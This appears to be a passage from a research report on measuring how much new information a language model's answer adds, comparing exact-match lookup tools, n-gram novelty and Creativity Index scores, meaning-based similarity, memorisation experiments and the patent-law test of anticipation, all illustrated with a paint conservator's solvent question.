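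*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little text in common with the training data. Most of the matching text was in the model's reasoning rather than its final judgments. The paper takes this as evidence against the simple explanation that the model repeats memorised moral decisions. The lack of matches is good evidence that the model didn't copy its answers word for word, but weaker evidence that the judgments were its own. A model could memorise a common opinion and express it in new words or another language, and exact lookup would miss both.

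*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer search engine that accepts substituted, added or missing words and searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and looks for phrases whose words are close enough to those in the query. It found leaked test questions that exact lookup had missed.

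This flexibility is a problem when the exact facts matter. On a scale where identical phrases score 1, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62, though they are different awards. Similarly, a page about one solvent would not answer a conservator's question about another, however similar the two are.

### The conservator's answer in OLMoTrace

The model's reply to the conservator was "Yes, S will lift V without harming P." Its only matches with pages A and B are the single tokens "S", "V" and "P". In the full training data, common phrases such as "without harming" would match many other pages. Because the reply has only about ten tokens, OLMoTrace would keep just one span, probably one that includes a rare name such as V, and show up to ten passages containing that span. Pages A and B support the reply but share no phrase with it, so they would appear only by luck.

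Suppose the model had instead written, "S dissolves V and leaves P unharmed." The meaning is practically the same, but "S dissolves V" matches page A and "leaves P unharmed" matches page B. In an answer long enough for OLMoTrace to keep both spans, it could highlight six of the seven words. The sentence would look copied, even though no page says that S does both. The only word not highlighted would be "and", where the model combined the two claims and might be wrong.

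An evaluator who relied on the share of matching text would call the first reply new and the second old. The n-gram novelty scores in the next section use the same kind of lookup, so they have the same problem.

### Searching for several terms at once

infini-gram can also search for documents that contain several terms, without requiring the words in between to match. The query "S AND V" would find page A however its author phrased the sentence, as long as both names appeared. This makes it less sensitive to wording than OLMoTrace.

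In infini-gram's online service, though, the terms have to be close together. According to its guide, *API Endpoint*, the default limit is 100 tokens between neighbouring terms, and users can raise it to 1,000. The *Python Package*, which people run on their own computers, has no fixed limit. If a term occurs more than 50,000 times, the online service checks only a random sample of the documents and can miss matches. The guide warns that a search for "birds AND oil" may therefore return zero, so a zero count for common words doesn't prove that no document contains both.

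Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, showed how much information these counts can contain. They took 719 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exams, each describing a patient and offering five possible diagnoses. They used GPT-4o to pick out the main symptoms, such as double vision and a drooping eyelid, and infini-gram to count how often each diagnosis was named within 1,000 tokens of each symptom in the training data of an OLMo model. They then combined the counts with a simple formula, adjusting for how common each diagnosis was in the text, and chose the diagnosis with the highest score. This method was correct 46.7% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the OLMo model and 20% for random guessing.

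The formula combines evidence from separate documents in a sense, since one page may link the diagnosis to double vision and another may link it to the eyelid. But the exam supplied the five diagnoses, and each count depends on documents that mention a diagnosis and a symptom together. infini-gram also doesn't check what a document says about the diagnosis and symptom, so a page that rules out a diagnosis because of a symptom counts the same as a page that confirms it.

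The conservator needs to know about V and P, which no document mentions together. "V AND P" returns nothing, even without the limit on distance, because an AND query requires all of its terms to be in the same document. Searching for "S AND V" and then "S AND P" would find both pages, but the conservator would have to think of splitting the question, as with an ordinary search engine. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* doesn't offer AND queries, so its users can search web crawls for only one string at a time.

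### Models with secret training data

Tracing an answer to a model's training data requires access to that data. Barmina and colleagues had to rule out most open-weight models for this reason. Gurioli and colleagues point out that no method of tracing an answer afterwards can work if the developer keeps the data secret, and they call for developers to publish the data, or at least a searchable index of it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which isn't enough to look up a specific sentence.

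Developers could run the search themselves. Liu and colleagues say that OLMoTrace can work with any model if whoever runs it has the full training data. A large company could probably manage the storage and computing. Barmina and colleagues' index for the newer OLMo 3 model required 52 TB of storage and between 60,000 and 70,000 hours of processor time. But outsiders would have to trust the results. A match would also not prove that the text was public, since companies train on material they have licensed, commissioned or generated with other models. Under California's SB 53, text that exists only in a company's private training data is unlikely to count as "publicly accessible".

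When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can compare its model's output with text from the web instead. Barmina and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Aerni and colleagues compared chatbots' output with a 10 TB snapshot of the web. Up to 15% of the text the chatbots wrote in response to ordinary requests was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the snapshot. The overlap with the training data could be higher, because the snapshot was only a stand-in for it.

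The web is arguably a better corpus than training data for measuring what an answer adds to public text, since a person with a search engine can't search a company's training data. But the available indexes cover only part of the web. infini-gram mini's guide lists seven monthly crawls, the latest from July 2025, so none of them include pages published in 2026.

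## Scores for how much of a text is new

An exact lookup shows whether one string occurs in a reference corpus. To score a whole answer, researchers run many lookups and calculate what share of the text doesn't occur in the corpus. They designed these scores to find out how much language models copy, and later used them to measure creativity. The scores are poorly suited to measuring how much information an answer adds, because unusual wording raises them whether it expresses a new fact, an old fact or a mistake.

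### The n-novelty curve

The simplest score is n-gram novelty, the share of a text's runs of n words or tokens that don't occur in the corpus. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues introduced it in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) as part of a set of tests called RAVEN. The score depends heavily on n, because almost all the individual words in an answer occur somewhere in a large corpus but almost no runs of 50 words do. Researchers therefore calculate it for many values of n and plot an n-novelty curve.

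*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates the calculation with letters instead of words. The example corpus has two documents, "hello" and "world", and the text to check is "lloyd".

| n | n-grams in "lloyd" | Not in the corpus | n-novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
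| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

The curve never falls as n grows, because any run that contains a new piece is itself new.

Merrill and colleagues also define the non-novel suffix length. At each position in the text, this is the length of the longest string that ends there and occurs in the corpus. For "lloyd" the lengths are 1 (l), 2 (ll), 3 (llo), 0 (no string ending in y occurs) and 1 (d), so the mean is 1.4 and the maximum is 3. Here a higher number means more copying. The maximum helps to catch a long copied passage that would barely change the n-novelty because the rest of the text is original.

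These lengths are enough to draw the whole curve. An n-gram is new exactly when the longest match ending at its last letter is shorter than n, so:

n-novelty = (positions with a match shorter than n − (n − 1)) / (length of the text − (n − 1))

Subtracting n − 1 removes the first n − 1 positions, which are too early in the text for an n-gram to end there. For n = 2, three positions in "lloyd" have a match shorter than 2. Subtracting the first position leaves two new pairs out of four, as in the table.

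Rusty-DAWG, the search program that Merrill and colleagues built, finds all the lengths in one pass through the text, and a larger corpus doesn't slow it down. But its index takes about four times as much storage as a suffix array.

### Models compared with people

People repeat common phrases too, so a model's score means little without human text to compare it with. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on about 7.7 billion words from web pages, and three models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. They had each model continue 1,000 passages that weren't in its training data, then compared the results with the original human-written continuations.

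In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of two-word runs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word runs, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human text. For runs longer than six words, a larger share of the models' runs were new. But the models occasionally copied very long passages, including some of more than 1,000 words by GPT-2. McCoy and colleagues suspect that this happens when the training data repeats a passage. The Wikipedia collection had 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition. All three models produced one 100-word passage that occurs 56 times in the collection.

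Merrill and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Pythia, a larger model whose training data contained 334 billion tokens. About 8% of Pythia's two-token runs were new, compared with 5% in human text. For ten-token runs, the figures were 93% and 98%. The researchers suggest that the size of the model and its training data may explain the reversal.

The choice of human text probably matters too. McCoy and colleagues used text held back from the same collection as the training data. When Merrill and colleagues tried that, a quarter of the human documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, because the collection contained many duplicates. The model's text therefore looked newer than the human text for runs of every length. When they instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the training data was collected, the model appeared to copy more long runs than people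 do.

Changing how a model picks tokens can also change its score, without changing what it has learned. Models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, and lowering a setting called temperature makes them pick the most likely tokens more often. When Merrill and colleagues lowered Pythia's temperature to half its normal value, the share of new ten-token runs fell from 93% to 71%. McCoy and colleagues found that every change of settings that made the text newer also made it worse, as measured by how well another model could predict it.

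Both teams warn that bad text can score well. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model producing random nonsense would be highly novel. They also examined words that GPT-2 had invented and found that about 96% were well formed and 94% fitted the grammar of the sentence, but the meaning was wrong more often than in human text. In one case, GPT-2 gave a device's weight as 1,240 lb, or 735 kg. Both weights counted as new words, although the correct conversion is about 562 kg.

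### The Creativity Index and DJ Search

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine the different lengths into one number, the Creativity Index. They first calculate a text's uniqueness at a given length L, which is the share of its words that aren't part of any run of L or more words found on the web. They then add up the results for lengths from 5 to 12:

uniq(L) = words that are in no matching run of L or more words / all words in the text

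Creativity Index = uniq(5) + uniq(6) + … + uniq(12)

The index uses run lengths from 5 to 12 words because below 5 almost every word is in some matching run, and above 12 almost none are. It adds up eight terms, one for each length, each between 0 and 1, so it ranges from 0 to 8. Suppose a 20-word answer contains one eight-word run from a web page and no other match of five words or more. For lengths 5 to 8, 12 of the 20 words are unique, so each term is 0.6. For lengths 9 to 12, all 20 words are unique, so each term is 1. The index is 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 1 = 6.4.

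A computer could look up every run of five or more words separately, but a 300-word text has about 44,000 of them. Lu and colleagues' search program, DJ Search, slides a window along the text instead:

1. It looks up the first five words.
2. If they occur in the corpus, it extends the window by one word and looks again.
3. If they don't, it moves the start of the window forward by one word, always keeping at least five words inside.

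The window never has to move back, because if a six-word run occurs in the corpus, its last five words must occur too and don't need to be checked again. Each lookup moves the start or the end of the window forward, so a 300-word text needs at most 600 lookups. Doubling the length of the text doubles this limit, while the slow method would need about four times as many lookups.

DJ Search uses infini-gram to find exact matches. If it finds none, it looks for a close paraphrase in the documents that share the most distinctive vocabulary with the text. Like SoftMatcha 2, it represents each word as a list of numbers. It measures the distance from each word in one phrase to the nearest word in the other, then averages these distances. It does the same in the other direction and keeps the larger average. If that average is small enough, DJ Search counts the phrases as a match. Lu and colleagues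 can calculate the distances between all pairs of words in advance, which keeps the comparison fast.

The method ignores word order, so it assigns a distance of zero between "S dissolves V" and "V dissolves S". The sliding window is also less reliable for paraphrases than for exact matches, because part of a matching phrase doesn't always match. Dropping a word that matched perfectly can raise the average distance of the remaining words.

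### What Lu and colleagues found

Lu and colleagues took extracts from novels, popular modern poems and famous speeches, and had five language models, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT, write their own versions from the first sentence or line. They compared the human and model texts with a crawl of 900 million web documents. Counting only exact matches, the index was higher for the human texts than for the models' versions, by 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches, an average of 66.2%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

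When paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%, so much of the models' text that looked original word for word was close to something on the web. Training models on people's ratings of their answers lowered the index by 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when paraphrases did too. Lu and colleagues speculate that the models had settled into a style that raters like. If so, most of the drop came from how the models phrased things rather than what they wrote about.

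The human writers were professionals and historical figures, so the results don't show that models copy more than ordinary people do. The models are also several generations old.

The index also depends on what is in the corpus. A famous speech would score zero if the corpus contained its transcript, so Lu and colleagues removed pages that copied, quoted or cited the older human texts. Newer models can score too high. GPT-4's training data ran about two years past the crawl and included private text, so anything it repeated from those sources would have counted as original. Lu and colleagues replaced the web with text written by three open-weight models of a similar age, and novelists still scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. That comparison shows how much GPT-4 writes like other models, not how much of its text is on the web.

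### Scoring four answers to the conservator

Suppose the corpus is the two web pages from the conservator example, page A ("S dissolves V") and page B ("S leaves P unharmed"). The table gives the n-novelty of four possible answers, counted in whole words.

| Answer | What it is | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V comes off with S | Paraphrase of page A | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| S dissolves V and leaves P unharmed | Right, and needs both pages | 14% | 33% | 60% |
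| S dissolves V and leaves P ruined | Wrong | 29% | 50% | 80% |
| V unharmed dissolves P leaves S | Nonsense | 0% | 100% | 100% |

For runs of two or three words, the only useful answer gets the lowest score, while every pair of words in the paraphrase counts as new. The wrong answer scores higher than the right one at every run length because "ruined" isn't on either page and "unharmed" is. Shuffling the words of the two pages produces a perfect score for runs of two or more words.

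A real corpus would change these figures. "Comes off with" is a common phrase, so the paraphrase would score lower, and the wrong answer would lose its lead if many pages contained "leaves P ruined". But the scores would still depend on how common each phrase is, which doesn't show whether it is true.

The Creativity Index can't distinguish between the four answers. None contains a run of five words from either page, so each gets the maximum score of 8 if only exact matches count.

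Merrill and colleagues suggest that n-gram novelty might at least set an upper limit on how new a text's meaning is, because repeating someone's words usually means repeating their ideas. This argument is reasonable for long passages, since an answer copied in full from one web page adds nothing to that page. It is weaker for scattered facts, because copied phrases can form a new statement, as they do in the correct answer above.

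### Professional writers' judgements of new wording

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether new wording is a sign of creative writing. They hired 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction. Half of the passages in the main study came from the *New Yorker*, and two OLMo models wrote the rest from summaries of the published ones. Saakyan and colleagues split each passage into short expressions at the punctuation marks and asked the writers whether each expression in a sample made sense by itself, made sense in context, and was original. Expressions that met all three criteria counted as creative. The study collected 8,618 annotations, including those from a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

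One study measured n-gram novelty by using infini-gram to estimate how improbable each expression was, given the word sequences in the models' training data. Among the quarter of expressions with the newest wording, about 91% of annotations did not rate the expression as creative, and for 79% of the expressions, no writer who read them gave that rating. About a quarter of the creative expressions scored below average for novelty, including one that a writer praised, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" had very unusual wording but didn't make sense in context.

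The 91% figure is high because creative expressions were rare overall. Only about 7% of all annotations rated an expression as original, and the rate among the newest wording was slightly higher, at 9%. When novelty rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a writer would call an expression creative roughly doubled. New wording is still a weak sign of creativity, and anyone using it alone to pick out creative expressions would usually be wrong.

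Whether new wording makes sense matters more for judging a model's answers. In the OLMo models' text, newer wording was less likely to make sense in context, and the effect was stronger for the larger model. Human text showed no such effect. A high score for these models' writing therefore partly reflects errors. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a similar trend, but with only five passages from each, the result was not statistically significant. The writers judged fiction and didn't check any facts, so the study supports a conclusion about information only by analogy.

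The evidence on the Creativity Index is mixed. Saakyan and colleagues tested it on pairs of passages in which trained writers and language models had imitated famous authors, and it predicted which passage experts preferred. But the index did not significantly improve the predictions after they accounted for how many original expressions GPT-5 found in each passage. Since the index separates human writing from model writing well, it may have predicted the experts' preferences only because they tended to like the human versions.

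In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected people's ratings of 200 short stories, half of them by language models, and found almost no relationship between the ratings and the index. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the index's correlation with creativity was 0.07. It was no higher than 0.11 for any of ten other qualities, including novelty, originality and surprise. An earlier review, *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), concluded that the index captures a text's structure but not its meaning.

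### Deleting text and training again

These studies show that new wording can have little value, and another experiment shows that it can also be a near copy of something in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) is by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, a different team from the one behind infini-gram. They removed passages from a model's training data and checked whether a new model trained without them could still produce them. The experiment had five steps.

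1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The main model had 1.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and they repeated the experiment with three other sizes.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and recorded the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The main model did this for 151,598 sequences.
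3. They deleted those sequences from the training data. The exact filter removed a stretch of text only if all 50 tokens matched a sequence. Stronger filters removed any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the sequences.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on each filtered set.
5. They gave each new model the same openings and counted how many sequences it still completed exactly.

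| Run of matching tokens that triggered deletion | Training data left | Sequences the new 1.6-billion model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (exact filter) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 69% | 1.1% |

The largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave nearly the same results. Even the strongest filter, which removed almost a third of the training data, left about 1% of the sequences.

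Liu and colleagues attribute most of this to near copies. For instance, the exact filter deleted a passage of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution but left pages that quoted the amendment with a small difference, such as "where in" for "wherein". Other sequences came from templates that websites reuse with a different name each time. They picked a few of the surviving sequences at random and found near copies of all of them in the original data, but didn't have the resources to search for the rest.

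As the filter got stronger, the remaining examples changed from quotations to patterns that a model could continue without having seen them, such as the alphabet, a ten times table or a list of consecutive dates. Liu and colleagues found no case where the model did anything more creative than continue such patterns.

One sequence the model could still complete after the strongest filtering was a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. The filter had removed training text that shared even five tokens in a row with the list, so the model had presumably learned the names and dates from pages that presented them differently. If an evaluator had scored the completed list against the filtered training data, every run of five or more tokens would have counted as new. Counting only exact matches, the evaluator would have given both this list and the ten times table the highest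 possible Creativity Index.

The result is strong evidence against treating a missing match as proof that text is original, because Liu and colleagues had removed the matches themselves. But the experiment doesn't show how often models reproduce text in ordinary use. The researchers started with passages that the first model had memorised, which makes the 40% much higher than a random sample would give. Their models were also small, and a larger one might do more than fill in patterns.

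Near copies are also common outside the laboratory. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that OLMo's training data contains reworded versions of most of the test questions it examined for at least one programming benchmark. The standard methods developers use to remove leaked test questions before training caught few of these versions. An n-gram score would also miss them and treat the test's wording as new.

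### Scores based on meaning

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, tried to account for paraphrases by comparing meanings. They convert a whole passage into a list of numbers that represents its content, and define its novelty as the distance to the nearest passage in the training data. They retrieve the 100 most similar chunks of training text, compare them with the model's output in smaller pieces, and take the closest match for each piece. They then divide the similarity by the typical similarity for new human writing of the same kind, so a result of 1 means the model's text is about as close to its training data as a person's would be.

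Davydov and colleagues applied this method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When SmolLM continued a human text, its scores were close to 1. When the models wrote without a text to continue, their output was closer to their training data. They also report that the models reused content over much longer stretches than word-for-word matching had shown, as one would expect if models often paraphrase.

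The conservator's paraphrase, "V comes off with S", would probably score as old under this method, because it means the same as page A. The right answer should be further from either page, since each covers only half of it. But the method compares an answer with one passage at a time, so the score can't show whether the missing half is on another page or nowhere. The wrong answer, that S would leave P ruined, is about the same three materials, so it would probably be at a similar distance.

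Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense easily counts as novel under their definition too. For part of their study, they therefore kept only correct answers. They could do this for school mathematics problems because the test comes with an answer key. The conservator has no answer key, and neither page A nor page B is enough to check whether the reply is correct.

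## The patent test of novelty

Patent offices grant patents only for new inventions, so their examiners regularly decide whether an earlier source already contains the invention. Examiners can recognise a paraphrase because they compare what texts mean, whereas exact lookup and n-gram scores compare wording. But they can't combine documents in this test, so anything assembled from separate sources counts as new.

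### How an examiner checks a claim

Each claim in a patent application is a single sentence that defines something the applicant wants to protect. The examiner compares it with the prior art, which is everything available to the public before a set date, usually the filing date. If a single item of prior art contains everything in the claim, the claim isn't new, and lawyers say the item anticipates it.

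1. The examiner interprets the claim. US examiners give the words their broadest reasonable meaning, which makes it easier for an earlier document to match.
2. The examiner splits the claim into elements, such as the parts of a machine or the steps of a method.
3. The examiner searches for earlier documents that might contain those elements.
4. The examiner checks each document separately for every element. If even one element is missing, the claim is new compared with that document.

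In the US, the rule comes from a 1987 court case, *Verdegaal Bros. v. Union Oil*. *Anticipation*, a section of the US patent office's manual for examiners, quotes the case's requirement that a single earlier source describe "each and every element" of the claim, either expressly or inherently. In *In re Bond* (1990), the court held that a document can disclose an element without using the same terms as the claim, so an old page about a screw can defeat a claim to a "threaded fastener".

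### All the elements in one place

A document can mention every element of a claim and still not anticipate it. *Net MoneyIN v. VeriSign* (2008) concerned a patent on paying by credit card over the internet. One claim covered a system of five links between computers, including one that carries card details from the customer to a payment processor. An earlier document contained all five links, but across two payment protocols, neither of which had all five. The trial judge thought that simply combining the two would produce the claimed system, and ruled that the claim wasn't new.

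The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, reversed that ruling. It held that one document must contain all the elements "arranged or combined in the same way as in the claim". It accepted that the differences might be slight, but said that even slight differences are judged under the second patent test, obviousness, in which examiners may combine documents.

They also cited their earlier decision in *Ecolochem* (2000), which concerned removing oxygen from water. The patent claimed a method that used a certain chemical with a particular filter bed. An article had described using that filter bed with a different chemical, and had mentioned in a separate passage that the claimed chemical also removes oxygen. Because nothing in the article linked the claimed chemical to the filter bed, the article did not anticipate the claim.

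The European Patent Office (EPO) has almost the same rule. The *Novelty* chapter of its guidelines forbids examiners to combine separate items of prior art. It also forbids them to combine different versions of an invention from one document, unless the document suggests doing so. The EPO's *Combinations within a prior art document*, a digest of appeal decisions, describes a case about two shears in the same catalogue. The appeal board compared the claim with each shear separately and refused to combine their features into a third.

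The digest also describes an exception in which an examiner may sometimes read a second document as part of the first, if the first refers specifically to it. A vague reference isn't enough. In one case, a document referred to the entire contents of three patents, each with many options, and the board held that this did not disclose the one option in the claim. By the same reasoning, two web pages might count as one source if the first tells readers what to look up on the second, but probably not if it only lists links.

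### What a document contains without stating it

A document can disclose an element without mentioning it if the element is always present in what the document describes. US lawyers call this inherent disclosure. According to *Inherent Anticipation*, a chapter of a legal treatise, a challenger must show that a skilled person would recognise the unmentioned element as "necessarily present". The skilled person is an imaginary competent practitioner, and patent lawyers read the prior art as that person would. An element that is usually or probably present does not meet this standard.

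A US patent office training course for examiners, *35 U.S.C. 102 & 103 Workshop* (2018), gives the example of a claim to treating a skin disorder with enough of a drug to block a certain process in the body. An earlier document describes the same treatment, with enough of the drug to reduce inflammation, but doesn't mention the process. A second document shows that the drug reduces inflammation by blocking that process. The course tells examiners they can reject the claim as not new. The second document adds no element, because it only shows what the treatment in the first document was already doing. It doesn't have to be older than the patent application.

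It also doesn't matter whether anyone knew about the inherent element at the time. Wiki Law School's *MPEP 2112*, a copy of the US manual's section on the subject, quotes *Toro v. Deere* (2004), which held that a necessary result of an earlier invention counts "even if that fact was unknown". This makes sense for patents because, if people could already use a treatment, a patent on the reason it works could stop them from using it.

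A document that describes one member of a class, such as a screw, anticipates a claim to the whole class, such as threaded fasteners. But a document about a class doesn't necessarily disclose each member. US examiners ask whether a skilled reader would "at once envisage" the particular member or combination in the claim. Suppose a page lists three solvents and two varnishes, and says that any of the solvents works on either varnish. A reader could easily picture each of the six combinations. If the page instead covered 200 solvents and 50 varnishes, there would be 10,000 combinations, and nobody would picture a particular one without being told to look for it.

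Lawyers can't use this test to supply an element that the document lacks entirely. BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 2131.02*, an annotated version of the manual, quotes a 2017 decision that limits the test to choosing among combinations the document already offers. If a page describes varnish V but not pigment P, a skilled reader who thinks of P while reading it has added P, however quickly the thought came.

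### Whether a skilled person could use it

An earlier document must also be enabling, which means that a skilled person could carry out the invention from it without undue experimentation. *Enablement Standard for Anticipatory Prior Art*, another chapter of the treatise, explains that a document giving only a new compound's formula, without describing how to make the compound, does not anticipate a claim to that compound.

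The USPTO's *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* illustrates the rule with two cases about plants. In *In re LeGrice* (1962), catalogues had printed colour pictures of some roses more than a year before the breeder applied for patents. The court held that the pictures didn't give the public the roses, because breeders couldn't reproduce the roses without information on grafting that the catalogues lacked. In a 1992 case about a variety of cotton, published descriptions did count because the seeds were on sale and a grower could plant them.

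In practice, the enablement requirement is fairly weak. Examiners presume that a document is enabling, and the applicant has to show that it isn't. The skilled person can fill gaps with ordinary professional knowledge, and the document doesn't have to prove that the invention works well. Examiners can also cite other documents to show that people knew how to make what the main document describes. In *In re Donohue* (1985), the court upheld a rejection based on a publication that disclosed a compound and two patents that taught a general process for making compounds of that class. So even under the novelty test, the knowledge needed to carry out an invention can come from several documents, as long as one document contains every element of the claim.

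This part of the test resembles an uplift study in that it depends on what a person could do with the information, but here the person is already competent. If a terse article is enough for an expert, it anticipates the claim even if a beginner couldn't understand it. A language model that turned the article into an explanation beginners could follow would add nothing new by this standard, although it might greatly help the "novices" in OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk.

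### What counts as public

California's SB 53 does not define "publicly accessible". US patent courts have spent decades interpreting a similar phrase, "printed publication". Under the USPTO's *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art*, a document qualifies if interested people with ordinary skill in the subject could find it with reasonable diligence.

One library copy can be enough to make a text public. In the Federal Circuit's *In re Hall* (1986), the patent office relied on a German doctoral thesis to reject Hall's application. According to the University of Notre Dame's case summary, *In re Hall*, Freiburg University's library received copies in November 1977 and made them available the next month, about two and a half months before the cut-off date. Hall argued that nobody had proved when the library catalogued the thesis, and that a single catalogued thesis in one university library wasn't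 accessible enough. The court rejected both arguments, relying partly on a librarian's sworn account of how the library routinely handled theses. Examiners don't have to prove that anyone "actually looked at" a publication if the public could reach it through a library, according to Wiki Law School's *MPEP 2128*.

A document on a library shelf may still not be public. The USPTO's *Level of Public Accessibility Required* contrasts *Hall* with cases in which theses did not count as public. In one, the library had catalogued the theses by student name rather than subject, so a person interested in the topic had no sensible way to find them. In another, only the three members of a graduate committee had access to the thesis.

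If a California court had to decide how SB 53 applies to a bulletin that survives in one museum library, it might follow these cases and ask whether a person researching the subject could have found the bulletin through the catalogue. It wouldn't have to, since the patent cases interpret a different law with a different purpose.

In Europe, a talk or a product can count as prior art, just as a document can, if the public had access to it before the filing date. In July 2025, the EPO's highest judicial body, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, decided how this applies to products that people can buy but can't copy. The case, G 1/23, concerned a Mitsui Chemicals patent on material for sealing solar cells. Borealis opposed the patent, and the two companies disagreed about whether a polymer already on the market counted as prior art.

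According to the EPO's *Press Communiqué of 2 July 2025 concerning decision G 1/23 ("Solar cell")* (2025), the Enlarged Board wrote in a 1992 opinion that a product's chemical composition is prior art when a skilled person can analyse and reproduce the product. Some later boards concluded that a product nobody else could reproduce was not prior art, even if anyone could buy it. The Enlarged Board rejected that conclusion in G 1/23, reasoning that a skilled person can also "reproduce" a product by buying more of it. The headnote in the EPO's *G 0001/23* (2025) states that public technical information about such a product is also prior art, whether or not anyone could copy the product.

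The Enlarged Board also considered products that a manufacturer later changes or withdraws. Such a product remains prior art, although it may be harder to prove what it contained. A reference corpus for a language model, by contrast, contains only text. A checker who searched the whole web for a polymer's composition might find nothing, even though a laboratory could have bought the polymer and measured it.

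### The conservator's answer as a patent claim

Suppose the conservator tried to patent a method of cleaning a painting by applying solvent S to varnish V over pigment P, to remove V without harming P. Page A ("S dissolves V") discloses the solvent, the varnish and the varnish's removal. Page B ("S leaves P unharmed") discloses the solvent, the pigment and the absence of damage. Every element is public, but no single page discloses them all, so the method is new. The table shows how an examiner would probably decide if the earlier sources were different.

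| What is already public | Is the method new? |
|---|---|
| Page A covers the varnish and page B covers the pigment | Yes |
| One manual contains both sentences in unconnected chapters | Yes |
| One page reads "V comes off with S, and P survives" | No |
| One page recommends three solvents, including S, for removing V from P safely | No |
| A catalogue lists, by subject, the only copy of a thesis with the whole answer | No |
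| The catalogue lists that thesis only under its author's name | Probably yes |
| A 1974 report describes removing V from a painting with S, and later tests show that the painting contained P | Probably not, if S never harms P |

In the third row, the page shares no two-word phrase with the model's reply, "S will lift V without harming P", but an examiner would see that the page already contains the answer. The examiner would also avoid the opposite mistake of treating "S dissolves V and leaves P unharmed" as copied, because neither page A nor page B discloses the method.

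The last row is a problem for anyone measuring whether an answer adds information. The conservators in 1974 may not have known that their painting contained P, so learning that S is safe for P could be useful to someone today, even though the method is old. Whether anyone understood what they were doing matters a great deal to an evaluator, but not to a patent examiner, who is protecting the public's freedom to keep doing it.

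Novelty also does not show that an answer is right, and neither does a high n-gram score. Patent offices have separate requirements to deal with inventions that don't work.

Combinations count as new because anticipation depends on whether someone had already made and disclosed the same invention. In *Net MoneyIN*, nobody had disclosed a system with all five links. Patent offices can let trivial combinations pass the novelty test because they later reject many of them as obvious. An evaluator who used only the novelty test would have no second stage and would call nearly any detailed answer new.

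More detail makes this worse, because one extra element is enough to avoid anticipation. If a public page contained the conservator's whole method, "use S to remove V from P on a Tuesday" would still count as new. When examiners reject a claim, applicants usually add more sensible limits than that until no single document contains every element of the claim. In the training data for *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025), the US claims that counted as new averaged 216 words, compared with 112 for those that didn't.

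A chatbot's reply has no official claims, so the result also depends on how an evaluator divides it up. If the evaluator treats a two-page reply as one long claim, the reply will count as new because no earlier document will contain every detail. The same reply will look old if the evaluator checks one sentence at a time, since most of the sentences will have a source. A developer who matched an answer to the web piece by piece under SB 53 would be using the second approach.

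### How well language models apply the test

Ikoma and Mitamura tested whether language models could do the comparison in the examiner's fourth step, using US computing applications that examiners had rejected for lack of novelty. They gave the models a claim and the passages the examiner had cited, and asked whether the passages contained every element of the claim. They used the original claims as the "not new" cases and the applicants' amended claims, which the office had accepted, as the "new" cases. The cited passages were the same for both.

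Random guessing would have been right half the time. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, did best, with 62.4% correct. One of the researchers tried 20 examples and got 12 right. That sample is far too small to compare people with models, but the result suggests the task is hard without the drawings and the rest of the documents.

Llama's mistakes were mostly in calling old claims new. It recognised 92% of the claims that were new but only 33% of those that weren't. When Ikoma and Mitamura read 20 of its explanations, they found six wrong verdicts, all of which called an old claim new. In three of the six, the model had missed something that the earlier text implied but didn't state. In another explanation, it reached the right verdict but failed to see that a specific computer instruction in the earlier text was an example of the broader type in the claim. The model therefore had trouble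 with the matters covered by the doctrines on inherent disclosure and on classes, and in those cases it tended to judge by what the text stated explicitly.

Some models did better without the earlier text. GPT-4o reached 72.9% from the claim alone, but no more than 58.0% with the cited passages. It had probably learned what accepted claims look like. Accepted claims are longer, and Ikoma and Mitamura balanced the lengths in their training data but not in the test.

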